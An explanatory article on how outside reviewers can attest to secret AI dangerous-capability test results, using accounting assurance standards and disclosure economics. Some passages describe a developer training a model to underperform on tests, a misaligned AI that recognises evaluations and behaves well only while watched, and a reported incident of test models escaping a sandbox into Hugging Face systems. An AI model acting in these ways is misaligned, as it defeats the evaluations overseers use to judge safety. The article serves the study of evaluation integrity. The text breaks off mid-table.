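# Third-party attestation of undisclosed AI evaluation results

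## What a third-party attestation is and why AI test results are withheld

In a third-party attestation, someone other than an AI model's developer signs a statement that a particular claim about the model or the developer's practices is true. The signer has examined the evidence for the claim, but the public usually hasn't, because the developer or the tester keeps the test questions, scores or internal documents secret. Accountants and nuclear inspectors have issued similar statements for decades, but the practice is new in AI.

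Much of the secret evidence comes from dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that would help someone cause large-scale harm, such as fixing a failed virology experiment or breaking into a computer network. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Others are uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. Still others are red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to get the model to produce harmful output. Developers publish some of the results in model reports, also called system cards.

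A test score is hard to interpret without knowing what score would be worrying. Many developers have published safety frameworks with thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which the developer has said it will act, for instance by adding safeguards. These thresholds describe real-world abilities, which tests measure only indirectly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, shows how a score can relate to a threshold, using a hypothetical benchmark on laboratory troubleshooting. The concern in the example is that a small group with about $15,000 and no education beyond an undergraduate science degree might try to make a dangerous pathogen. Undergraduates score 60% on the test. Real laboratory work is harder than multiple choice, so a model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert-level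 skill, and the evaluators treat the capability as "ruled out". A score above 60% is only minor evidence that the capability exists, and it calls for more testing. The evaluators in the example registered the cutoff before they ran the test, so they could not change it to suit the result.

### Why the details stay secret

The clearest reason to withhold AI test results is the risk of misuse. A good biological test question covers the step where real attempts fail, so a list of questions shows an attacker which steps matter, even without the answers. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns of information hazards, where the content itself helps an attacker, and attention hazards, where publication points people towards a possibility they had not considered.

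Secrecy also protects the test. A model that has seen the questions in training may recall answers it could not have worked out, a problem known as contamination. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of 31 models that an earlier team examined, and later work which found that scores are inflated more in larger models. On a test of dangerous skills, accidental contamination would raise the score and cause a false alarm. A developer who knew the test content could also deliberately train a model to underperform on specific tasks, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives as a reason to hide that content from developers. The usual comparison is Volkswagen's emissions software, which recognised the official test from inputs such as steering-wheel position and barometric pressure, and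 changed how the car ran. An AI developer would hardly need such detection, since it usually knows when a test is taking place.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list the commercial secrets that developers guard: the weights (a model's learned numbers, which cost tens of millions of dollars to produce for the most advanced systems of the time), the architecture, the training methods and the training data. Test results can leak some of this, because an outsider can infer parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to its next word. Companies can also abuse commercial secrecy more easily than the other reasons for withholding results. Hiding its training data can shield a company from copyright claims, and being vague about versions would let it submit one model for testing and sell another.

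Governments can also have reasons to keep test material secret. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a test of cyber or weapons knowledge may contain material whose leak would damage national security, and the UK's AI Safety Institute has worked with government experts on tests in such fields. Where the questions draw on classified material, the law determines who may read them, and neither the developer nor the tester can waive the restriction.

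These reasons for withholding information apply to different people. Fear of misuse is a reason to exclude the general public but not a vetted biologist. Fear of contamination is a reason to exclude the developer, and commercial secrecy is a reason to exclude rivals and sometimes the tester. A reviewer therefore needs permission from several parties, who may not agree on what the reviewer can see.

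### What the industry treats as publishable

The Frontier Model Forum's brief sorts the details of a biological evaluation into three tiers. It records preliminary thinking among the Forum's member firms and does not bind them.

| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; outline of methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of human participants; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings in outline\*; limitations |
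| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation\*; how testers enhanced the model\* |
| 3. Private | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer or, where appropriate, a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities of a model\*; training data; private datasets |

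The Forum marks eight of its eighteen items with an asterisk, which means the item's tier depends on what the test found. For example, reports should normally name the models tested, but not if the name would lead attackers to an exploitable weakness. The weakness may be disclosed more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a set time such as twelve months.

The scheme is most awkward for claims that a model is *not* dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness for these "inability" claims. If the model lacks the skill, its results give an attacker little, and outsiders need the details to check the claim. Yet the second tier includes the enhancements, such as extra training or added software tools, that testers used to bring out the model's full ability. A low score can come from a half-hearted effort or an incapable model, and readers can't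 tell which unless they know how hard the testers tried. Many experts would publish this information, but the Forum found no consensus for doing so. It suggests that evaluators could at least give the number of hours they spent.

### A claim, a reviewer and a reader

Suppose a developer has trained a model, M. The developer's safety framework sets a threshold, T, at the point where a model would give meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer tests M and claims that it is below T, but will not publish the questions or the scores. An outside reviewer examines both under a confidentiality agreement and signs a public statement that M is below T for biological misuse. The reader, perhaps a legislator or an insurer, sees only that statement and cannot check the evidence for it. This hypothetical developer withholds more than it would under the Forum's tiers,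 where it would normally publish M's overall accuracy.

Accountants build their assurance work around the same three roles. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls them the responsible party (here the developer), the practitioner (the reviewer) and the users (the readers). ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets the international vocabulary for testing and certification, requires a third party to be independent of whoever provides the thing under examination and to have no interest in it as a user. Under this standard, an outside consultant who acts on a company's behalf and under its control still counts as the first party.

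The same standard defines attestation as the issue of a statement, based on a decision, "that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". For M, this means that T, as the specified requirement, must exist in writing before anyone can attest to it. The decision must follow a review of whether the evidence is suitable and adequate. Because the statement can only be positive, a decision against the developer produces no attestation, and the public is not told unless some other rule forces publication. A note adds that the assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee.

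Testing and auditing are easy to confuse with attestation. Running an evaluation is testing, which ISO/IEC define as determining a characteristic by a set procedure. A tester can report that M scored 52% and stop there. Auditors gather information and judge how far something meets stated requirements, and an audit may end with an attestation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for audits covering a whole company, including its information security and the models it uses only internally. The board, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, while outsiders might get a summary.

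The sentence about M would count as certification in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, where the word covers any third-party attestation about a product, process or claim. But the word could mislead, because in everyday use people expect a certified product to meet a published standard and the certifier to come back and check. The sentence about M concerns one model and one threshold, on the evidence available at one date, and includes no commitment to check again.

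A redacted report is the developer's own account with the dangerous or valuable parts removed. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a test item about modifying a pathogen. The redacted version shows the general form of the task, the length of the missing laboratory protocol (about 600 words), and the question's difficulty (54th percentile). But no outsider vouches for the missing text. McCaslin and colleagues' standard therefore combines redaction with third-party attestation. A developer may leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party supplies an attestation for the model report. However, the standard grades only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can still earn full marks. An attestation that merely confirmed the developer had shared the details would not show whether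 the test was good either.

### Checking the developer's work or measuring the model

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard accountants use for assurance on matters other than historical accounts, distinguishes two jobs that a "reviewer" might do. In an "attestation engagement", someone else measures the subject against the criteria (the benchmarks for judging it), and the practitioner then concludes whether the resulting information is free from material misstatement, including omissions. In a "direct engagement", the practitioner does the measuring. Either job can lead to reasonable assurance or to limited assurance, which is a weaker conclusion.

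Both jobs can produce the same statement about M, but they have different weaknesses. In the first, the developer chooses the questions, tries to get M's best performance and marks the answers. The reviewer might find no error in the marking even if the test is so hard that failing it shows little about whether M could help a novice. In the second, the reviewer brings new questions and runs M independently. The developer no longer controls the test, but the result depends on the reviewer's skill at drawing out what M can do, and it's possible that nobody else has checked the reviewer's marking.

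### When each side holds a secret

Direct measurement is also difficult because the developer won't hand over M's weights and the reviewer doesn't want to hand over the questions. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let $P_M$ be the information the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and $R_M$ the information the owner requires from the evaluator. Let $P_E$ and $R_E$ be the evaluator's equivalents. If $P_M \cap R_E$ is non-empty, the evaluator requires something the owner wants to hide, and there is a privacy problem. If $P_E \cap R_M$ is also non-empty, the problem is mutual.

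In M's case, the first overlap might contain a version of M without safeguards. Testers need this version to see M's full capabilities, and the developer restricts access to it because it will help with harmful requests. The second overlap is less obvious, since the developer has no explicit need to read the questions. But the developer may want to watch the evaluator work, to make sure it stays within agreed limits and protects secrets, and would see the questions while watching.

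The usual arrangement favours the developer. The evaluator sends questions through an interface that the developer runs, so the developer's machines receive them in readable form. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain such data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, dealt with the risk by testing OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withholding the fully private set. Evaluators have little leverage to ask for stronger protection, because they work by voluntary agreement and the developer can withdraw.

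One proposal is for a body that both sides trust to see the whole evaluation and give each side only the information it needs. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a version where the third party hosts the computers, receives both the model and the benchmark, and runs the test with both unencrypted. This requires no new technology. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the obstacles are that developers would have to give up some control over the process and somebody would have to make sure the intermediary was trustworthy and unbiased. The intermediary would also hold both the secret model and the secret benchmark, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark.

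Hardware can do part of the intermediary's job. A secure enclave is a computing environment that keeps its memory encrypted, even from the machine's owner, and produces a signed record of the software it is running. Both parties check that record before they send in their secrets. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial run by Anthropic, the UK institute and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions in place of real secrets, and the evaluation took under two hours.

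Trask and colleagues later ran a pilot in which staff at AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave on Google's cloud, using questions that no model had ever processed. The protection was incomplete because some of Google's proprietary code was not inspected, which AVERI knew and accepted, and because Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's record. An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user, and in this pilot the cloud provider also owned the model.

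Engineers also use "attestation" for the enclave's signed record, which identifies the software that ran. A person still has to make and sign a judgement on whether the questions fairly tested how much M could help a novice, and whether M's answers put it below T.

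## How much a reader can infer from a conclusion without the evidence

A reader who accepts the statement about M in place of the test results is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The reviewer saw enough of the evidence.
2. The reviewer's method could have detected the danger.
3. The reviewer would have reported bad news.
4. The public statement conveys what the reviewer found.

If all four are true, M is probably below T. But the reader can't check them from the statement alone, and even an honest reviewer can have too little access, use an inadequate method or word the statement imprecisely.

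### What happens when a premise is false

Limited access has already hampered an investigation. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Readers of METR's own report could allow for these limits because the report described them, but a one-line statement about M would leave them out.

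A reviewer with full access can still use a test that a dangerous model would pass, for example because the model recognises the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats an evaluation as a game between an evaluator and an AI that may be misaligned, meaning it has aims its developer doesn't want. If the evaluator doesn't deploy the AI, both get 0. If the evaluator deploys it and it takes the action it prefers, the AI gets 1 and the evaluator gets 1 or −1, depending on the action. An AI that can distinguish the test from deployment does best by behaving well during the test and doing as it likes once deployed, so it passes as reliably as a safe one. The paper's condition for a well-designed evaluation is that the AI can't tell the test from deployment, which also means it can't remember the test once deployed.

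The reader also has to believe that a bad result would have been made public. If the reviewer would have signed the same statement whatever M scored, the statement provides no evidence about the score. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

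A published conclusion may not match the reviewer's finding, or may go out of date. Charnock and colleagues list four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. Readers can easily mistake the second for a pass. Redactions can also remove the sentence that limits the conclusion, which is why Charnock and colleagues want the reviewer to keep editorial control and say whether any redaction is material. Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion could become misleading in some respects within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it.

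### The inference as a calculation

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which the statement should change a reader's mind. Let $D$ mean that M is dangerous (above T) and $S$ that a clean statement appears:

$$\frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(\text{safe} \mid S)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{safe})} \times \frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(S \mid \text{safe})}$$

The left side is the odds that M is dangerous after the reader has seen the statement. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of a clean statement if M is dangerous divided by its probability if M is safe. A smaller ratio makes the statement more reassuring.

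Suppose the reader starts with a 20% belief that M is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. The test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Let $c$ be the probability that somebody suppresses an adverse finding and a clean statement goes out instead. A dangerous model gets a clean statement if the test misses it, or if the test catches it and somebody suppresses the result:

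$$P(S \mid D) = 0.2 + 0.8c \qquad P(S \mid \text{safe}) = 0.9 + 0.1c$$

| $c$ | Likelihood ratio | Belief that M is dangerous, from a 20% start | From a 50% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 5% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 7% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 11% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 14% | 39% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 20% | 50% |

With no suppression, the statement lowers the reader's probability from 20% to about 5%. When $c$ is 0.3, the probability falls only to about 11%. When $c$ is 1, every model gets a clean statement, so the probability stays at 20%. Milgrom (1981, *Good News and Bad News*) calls such a signal neutral because it is equally likely whatever the truth is, and so doesn't change any prior belief.

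Improving the test does little to correct for suppression. If the reviewer has a perfect test, with no misses or false alarms, but $c$ stays at 0.3, the reader ends up at 7%. That is worse than the 5% they would reach with the flawed test and an honest reviewer. An inaccurate test does about as much harm as suppression. If an honest reviewer's test misses half of all dangerous models, the reader ends up at 12%.

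The miss rate accounts for poor access and weak methods, and $c$ accounts for the failure to report bad news. The formula doesn't account for misleading wording. A reader who takes a statement about biological misuse to mean that M is safe in general is applying the odds for one question to another.

These error rates are invented. Nobody has measured $c$ for AI reviewers, but field evidence from other industries shows that auditors skew their findings in a company's favor when that company picks and pays them.

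### Dropping a review before publication

A developer can keep a bad result from the public without corrupting anybody, by dropping the review before publication and hiring someone else. Suppose all the reviewers are honest, each has the error rates above, and the developer publishes the first clean statement it gets. With up to two attempts, a dangerous model gets a clean statement 36% of the time ($1 - 0.8^2$), and a reader who sees that statement should put the probability that the model is dangerous at 8%. That probability rises to 11% with three attempts, about the same as for a single reviewer with a suppression rate of 0.3, and to 14% with five.

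This assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they all use similar questions, or all work with the same restricted version of M, a model that fails one review will probably fail the next, and the developer gains less from trying again. But the reader usually doesn't know how many reviews there were. Reviewers could address this by announcing each review of M when it begins, with the date and scope. Readers could then count the reviews, although the announcements wouldn't tell them the results.

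If the developer drops the review and hires nobody else, no statement appears, and the reader has to decide what to make of that.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the basic argument with boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, the buyers know that the seller knows, and the seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude the box is empty. A seller who understands this does best to give the true number, even with no competitors and no law requiring disclosure.

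Milgrom reaches the same result with a salesman who can conceal any of his data but can't misreport it. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything relevant. By the same reasoning, if a developer had a way to show whether M was below T and didn't use it, the public should assume that M is above T.

The argument needs conditions that AI developers often don't meet. Grossman limits it to claims that are easy to make and that an outsider can check afterwards, such as the weight of a diamond. A patient can't check a doctor's claim that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," and might need four years of medical school to follow a proper account of the doctor's research. A developer's own claim that M is safe is similarly hard to check, and publishing the evidence would help attackers. Attestation partly solves these problems,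 because a developer that can have a trusted reviewer confirm the claim without releasing the questions has a weaker excuse for saying nothing.

When a developer publishes nothing, the public can't tell whether it had a result to hide. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he describes as an extreme assumption. He suggests making the number of data points random and unverifiable, but doesn't work that version out. Suppose, using the figures for M, that every developer has every model reviewed and publishes only clean results. Developers then publish nothing about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so silence should raise the reader's estimate that a model is dangerous from 20% to 67%. If half of all models never get a review, for reasons unrelated to danger, the estimate rises only to 29%. If nine in ten never get one, it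 rises only to 21%, because most of the models with no published result were never reviewed.

Sometimes the silent party has good news. In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2005) model senders and receivers who each have private information about the sender's quality. Among senders with good news, the weakest are the most eager to announce it, so an announcement can make the sender look bad. A well-regarded developer might therefore choose not to publish a pass on an undemanding test. In their model, the sender can be better off if a third party discloses the news or a rule requires disclosure.

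Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. Similarly, if a reviewer knows that a developer ran forty tests but sees only ten results, the reviewer should assume that the other thirty are no better than the worst of the ten.

### Why a certifier may choose to reveal little

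A reviewer that sells certificates decides how much they reveal. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) shows that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) describes an extreme case. Suppose buyers who know nothing about a particular product will pay 0.25 for it, and a certifier sells certificates for 0.25 without testing anything. Buyers assume that a seller without a certificate has the worst possible product, so every seller except the very worst buys one. Certified products still sell for 0.25, because the certificate tells buyers almost nothing, and the certifier keeps the whole amount.

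Celik and Strausz separate soft information, which the seller already has, from hard information, which only a new test can produce. Their monopoly certifier draws out all the soft information by offering certificates at different prices and letting buyers see which one the seller picks. It limits hard information because an accurate test attached to the cheaper certificate would tempt high-quality sellers, who are more likely to do well on the test, to choose it. The certifier would then have to offer them a better deal on the more expensive one. In the paper's running example, the certifier provides no hard information at all. The model assumes that the seller can't hide the result, but many AI reviewers deal with developers who can.

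Even the developer may not know what M can do for a novice until somebody tests it, so this is largely hard information. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect too little testing if one for-profit firm came to dominate AI attestation. Celik and Strausz similarly argue that regulators should concentrate on getting certifiers to gather information.

A thin statement doesn't prove this motive. A government institute isn't maximising profit, and an AI reviewer has security reasons to publish only "below T". Coarse statements are also common. According to *Coarse Grades*, pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which tests consumer products, typically keep exact results confidential. The theory's predictions depend on its assumptions. *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission* (Quesada and Peyrache, 2003) finds that when buyers dislike risk, the certifier fully discloses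 quality above a threshold and announces nothing below it. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets the seller choose the product's quality and finds that the certifier's best policy can range from full disclosure to partial, noisy disclosure.

### When a certifier can be bought

Economists call it capture when a certifier takes a reward for a favourable report. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, asks when fear for its reputation would keep a certifier honest. In the model, a new seller arrives each period with a product of random quality between 0 and 1. The certifier can test it for a price $p$, at a cost to itself of $k$, or take a bribe to declare it perfect. Buyers learn the true quality after using the product and never again trust a certifier they have caught. Strausz's condition for honesty can be rearranged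 as:

$$\lambda(1-p) \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(1-2p)(p-k)$$

The left side is the value to the certifier of the largest bribe a seller would pay. That bribe is $1-p$, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of it that benefits the certifier, since a bribe in kind is worth less than cash. On the right side, $(1-2p)(p-k)$ is the expected profit from one period of honest work, and $\delta$ is the weight the certifier gives to next period's income compared with this period's. With free testing, cash bribes and the monopoly price of 0.25, the bribe is 0.75 and the honest profit is 0.125 per period. The certifier stays honest only if it values its future profits at six or more periods of honest profit, which requires $\delta$ of at least about 0.86.

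Strausz's examples include Arthur Andersen and a German laboratory that tested for BSE, a cattle disease. Andersen approved Enron's false accounts, allegedly in exchange for lucrative side business, and collapsed after it was exposed, as the model would predict. The laboratory mainly wanted to cut costs, and its 40,000 unreliable tests led to the recall of meat from 26,000 animals in 2002.

AI reviewers are harder to discipline this way. Buyers in Strausz's model catch every false certificate, but M could be above T for years without anybody using it in an attack, and investigators might never trace an attack back to it. If the public caught only one false statement in ten, the certifier's future business would have to be worth sixty periods of profit instead of six. Legal penalties could make up some of the difference. AI reviewers also have repeat customers. In Strausz's basic model, each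 seller comes only once, so none can punish the certifier for honesty. But only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, and a reviewer who embarrasses one of them may lose access to its next model.

The two theories differ on the effect of competition. Lizzeri finds that rival certifiers can end up revealing everything. In Strausz's model, rivals split the future business, so each has less to lose from a scandal, and honest certification is cheapest when one firm does all of it. It is unclear which effect would be larger among AI reviewers. Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier who reveals less precise information faces a smaller threat of capture, because opaque rules limit the feasible bribes.

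### When a missing statement reveals the secret

Suppose a reviewer has issued a clean statement for each of a developer's last eight models, always in the week of release. If model M then comes out without one, readers can guess that the reviewer found a problem, even though nobody has leaked anything.

More careful drafting won't remove this problem. Suppose the reader starts with a 20% estimate that a model has a problem. Their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must also average 20%. If every model is reviewed, 76% receive a clean statement, which lowers the reader's estimate for those models to 5%. The estimate for the 24% that receive no statement must then rise to 67% to keep the average at 20%. A reviewer can make a missing statement less informative only by often withholding statements for reasons unrelated to the findings.

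The reader would learn only the conclusion, not the questions or the dangerous answers. The conclusion alone may be enough to do harm, since an attacker would learn from it which model to try. If the test drew on classified knowledge, a foreign government may also learn something about what M knows.

METR's confidentiality policy, as it stood in February 2026, warns staff against confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, because that "reveals information by exclusion". If staff always deny access when METR doesn't have it, refusing to answer reveals that it does. The policy also asks staff to avoid remarks such as "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task" outside official communication, since a claim about every lab is also a claim about each one. To avoid revealing information, staff give standard responses to sensitive questions and refer to unreleased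 models by animal codenames, even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean.

Standard responses work because they are the same whatever the truth is. A reviewer could do something similar with attestations by publishing every conclusion, good or bad, after a fixed delay. During the delay, readers could infer nothing from silence about M, and the developer would have time to add safeguards. However, people might be using M during that time, and M might change enough before publication to make the conclusion out of date.

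## Reasonable and limited assurance

A reader who sees only the sentence about M can't tell whether the reviewer spent an afternoon or a year on the review. Accountants handle this by offering two levels of assurance, each with its own wording. ISAE 3000 (Revised), the IAASB standard, calls the higher level reasonable assurance and the lower one limited assurance, and the reviewer must state in the report which one applies.

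### The risk the reviewer accepts

The levels differ in how much "engagement risk" the reviewer accepts, which is the risk of giving an inappropriate conclusion when the information under review is materially wrong. For M, it is the risk of signing a clean statement when M is above T. It doesn't include the opposite mistake of failing a safe model. Reasonable assurance requires the reviewer to reduce engagement risk to an "acceptably low level". Limited assurance allows more risk, as long as the work adds meaningfully to readers' confidence.

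The IAASB divides engagement risk into three parts. Inherent risk is the chance that the claim is wrong before anybody checks it. Control risk is the chance that the developer's checks fail to catch the mistake. Detection risk is the chance that the reviewer's procedures also miss it, and is the only part the reviewer directly influences. Suppose that 40% of claims like the one about M start out wrong and that the developer's checks catch half of those. Then 20% of claims are still wrong when they reach the reviewer, which is the starting belief in the earlier calculation. A reviewer who misses a fifth of the remaining errors will sign a false clean statement in 4% of reviews (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2). A reviewer who does a lighter review and misses half of them will do so in 10%.

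Real reviewers don't work with numbers like these. Under the standard, engagement risk is a matter of judgement, and reviewers can't ordinarily quantify the level of assurance. Limited assurance also ranges from work that raises readers' confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential to work that falls just short of reasonable assurance, so two limited-assurance statements can rest on very different amounts of work. How much assurance is meaningful depends partly on the harm a wrong conclusion would do. The IAASB accepts that in some cases only reasonable assurance will be enough, and a threshold for help with biological weapons looks like one of those cases.

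Reasonable assurance still isn't certainty. Reviewers test samples, they rely on judgement, and much of their evidence is persuasive without being conclusive.

### What the reviewer does at each level

For limited assurance, the reviewer identifies where a material error is likely and concentrates there. The reviewer may mostly ask staff questions and check whether the figures look plausible. For M, the reviewer might interview the team that ran the biology tests, compare M's scores with those of the developer's earlier models, and re-mark a small sample of answers.

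Reasonable assurance takes more work than limited assurance, and some of the work is different. The reviewer has to understand the developer's internal controls over the results and confirm that they exist by some means other than asking. To rely on a control, such as a rule that two people mark each answer separately, the reviewer must also test whether it worked. For M, the reviewer would probably rerun some of the tests, read the raw transcripts, and check that the model in the logs was M.

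Even in a limited assurance engagement, a reviewer who finds signs of a material error must keep working until it is clear whether there is one. The IAASB gives the example of criteria that permit a 10% error rate and a test that finds 9%, which is close enough to the limit that the reviewer may need to do more. A score of 58% for M against a cutoff of 60% would be a similar case.

A reviewer who sets out to give reasonable assurance but can't get enough evidence isn't allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason. Limited assurance is for reviewers who planned to do less work from the start.

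### How the conclusions read

A reasonable-assurance conclusion is worded positively and usually begins "In our opinion". A limited-assurance conclusion is worded negatively, with the reviewer reporting that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material error.

The negative form is a statement about the reviewer as much as about M, because someone who did no work could truthfully report that nothing had come to their attention. The standard therefore requires the reviewer to summarise the work done, and this summary is usually longer for limited assurance than for reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the summary must also state that the level of assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given.

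American accountants follow standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which calls engagements at these two levels examinations and reviews. An examination gives reasonable assurance and, according to the practitioner's guide *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, leads to an opinion on whether the subject meets the criteria in all material respects. A review gives limited assurance, and its aim, according to Deloitte's *AICPA Issues Revised Statement on Review Engagements* (2020), is to report whether the practitioner is aware of any "material modifications" that the subject needs. A review report must include an informative summary of the work and may contain an adverse conclusion (AICPA, 2020).

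The American and international rules differ on what happens when a reviewer can't get necessary evidence. ISAE 3000 allows a limited-assurance reviewer to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one. The Journal of Accountancy describes a proposal to let American reviewers do the same in reports dated on or after December 15, 2026. A broader revision of the American standards would take effect in June 2029, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards*.

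### Reporting findings without a conclusion

Accountants also offer a service called agreed-upon procedures, which gives no assurance. The accountant carries out a list of steps agreed with the client, and sometimes with the eventual readers, and reports the factual findings. For M, the report might read: "We put the 200 questions in the developer's test to M. It answered 104 correctly." Readers decide for themselves whether a score of 52% is reassuring.

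In an assurance engagement, the reviewer decides what work to do and may have to do more if something unexpected turns up. Under agreed-upon procedures, the accountant only has to carry out the listed steps, even if they make a poor test.

This service suits readers who can judge the procedures for themselves. It works poorly for secret evaluations because a reader who can't see the questions doesn't know what a score of 52% means. It would also publish the score, which the developer in this example wanted to withhold.

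### What makes criteria suitable

A reviewer may not accept an assurance engagement without suitable criteria for judging the claim. The IAASB lists five characteristics. T would have to meet all of them:

- Relevance: the result helps readers make decisions. A threshold about help for novices does this for a legislator worried about biological weapons.
- Completeness: the criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions. If T ignored what M can do with software tools attached, it would probably fail.
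- Reliability: different reviewers who apply the criteria in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the criteria are free from bias. A developer that wrote T after seeing M's scores would have trouble showing this.
- Understandability: readers can understand the result.

Reliability is the hardest requirement for T to meet. "Meaningful help to a novice" could mean that a novice finishes one laboratory step faster, or completes a whole process they would otherwise have failed. The IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. T would need definitions of the novice, the task and the amount of help, plus a rule for deciding from test results whether the threshold has been reached.

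Reviewers may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process. This presumption does not cover a threshold in a developer's own safety framework, so the reviewer must assess whether it is suitable.

Readers also need access to the criteria. For M, this would mean publishing T and the rule for deciding whether M has reached it. The test questions could stay secret because they count as evidence rather than criteria. If the rule would help an attacker, the developer could show it only to selected readers, but the report would then have to include a warning to everyone else that it may not suit their purposes.

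### When an error is material

An error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence decisions that readers base on the information. Suppose the developer's test has 200 questions and a cutoff of 60%, and the reviewer finds five correct answers that the developer marked wrong. If M had 70 correct answers before the correction, its score rises from 35% to 37.5%, which probably doesn't affect any reader's decision. If M had 116, the same correction raises its score from 58% to 60.5%, which is over the cutoff.

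The IAASB warns reviewers against looking only for errors that would be material individually, since several minor ones may together change the result. Omissions can also be material misstatements. A developer that reports M's score accurately but leaves out a better score from a differently prompted version of M has probably made one.

Materiality is the same at both levels of assurance because it depends on what readers need to know. A limited-assurance reviewer looks for errors of the same size but is less likely to find them.

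### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed conclusions

The reviewer can't give a clean conclusion if the claim is materially wrong, or if missing evidence could have had a material effect. The conclusion then depends on whether the problem is also "pervasive", meaning that it extends beyond one part of the claim, affects a substantial proportion of it, or is fundamental to understanding it.

| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
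|---|---|---|
| The claim is wrong | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
| The reviewer can't get the evidence | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion |

A qualified conclusion holds "except for" a stated matter. An adverse conclusion means that the reviewer rejects the claim. A disclaimer means that the reviewer doesn't have enough evidence to form a conclusion, so it is neither a weak pass nor a finding of danger.

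Suppose the reviewer tested M thoroughly but couldn't test it with one laboratory-planning tool attached. If the tool matters for only one part of T, a qualified conclusion may be enough. But if the developer refused to provide any version of M without safeguards, the gap would affect the whole claim. The reviewer should then disclaim a conclusion, because an "except for" qualification would exclude almost all of it.

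The reviewer can also withdraw, where the law allows it. A reviewer who expects before starting that the client's restrictions will lead to a disclaimer must normally refuse the work as an assurance engagement. These rules keep reviewers from putting their names to reviews that are unlikely to support a conclusion, but they can also leave the public without a report on M, and the absence of a report is hard to interpret.

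The table below shows the statement about M in each form. In practice, each would accompany a longer report that specifies the version of M, the dates and the criteria.

| Form | Statement about M | What the reviewer commits to |
|---|---|---|
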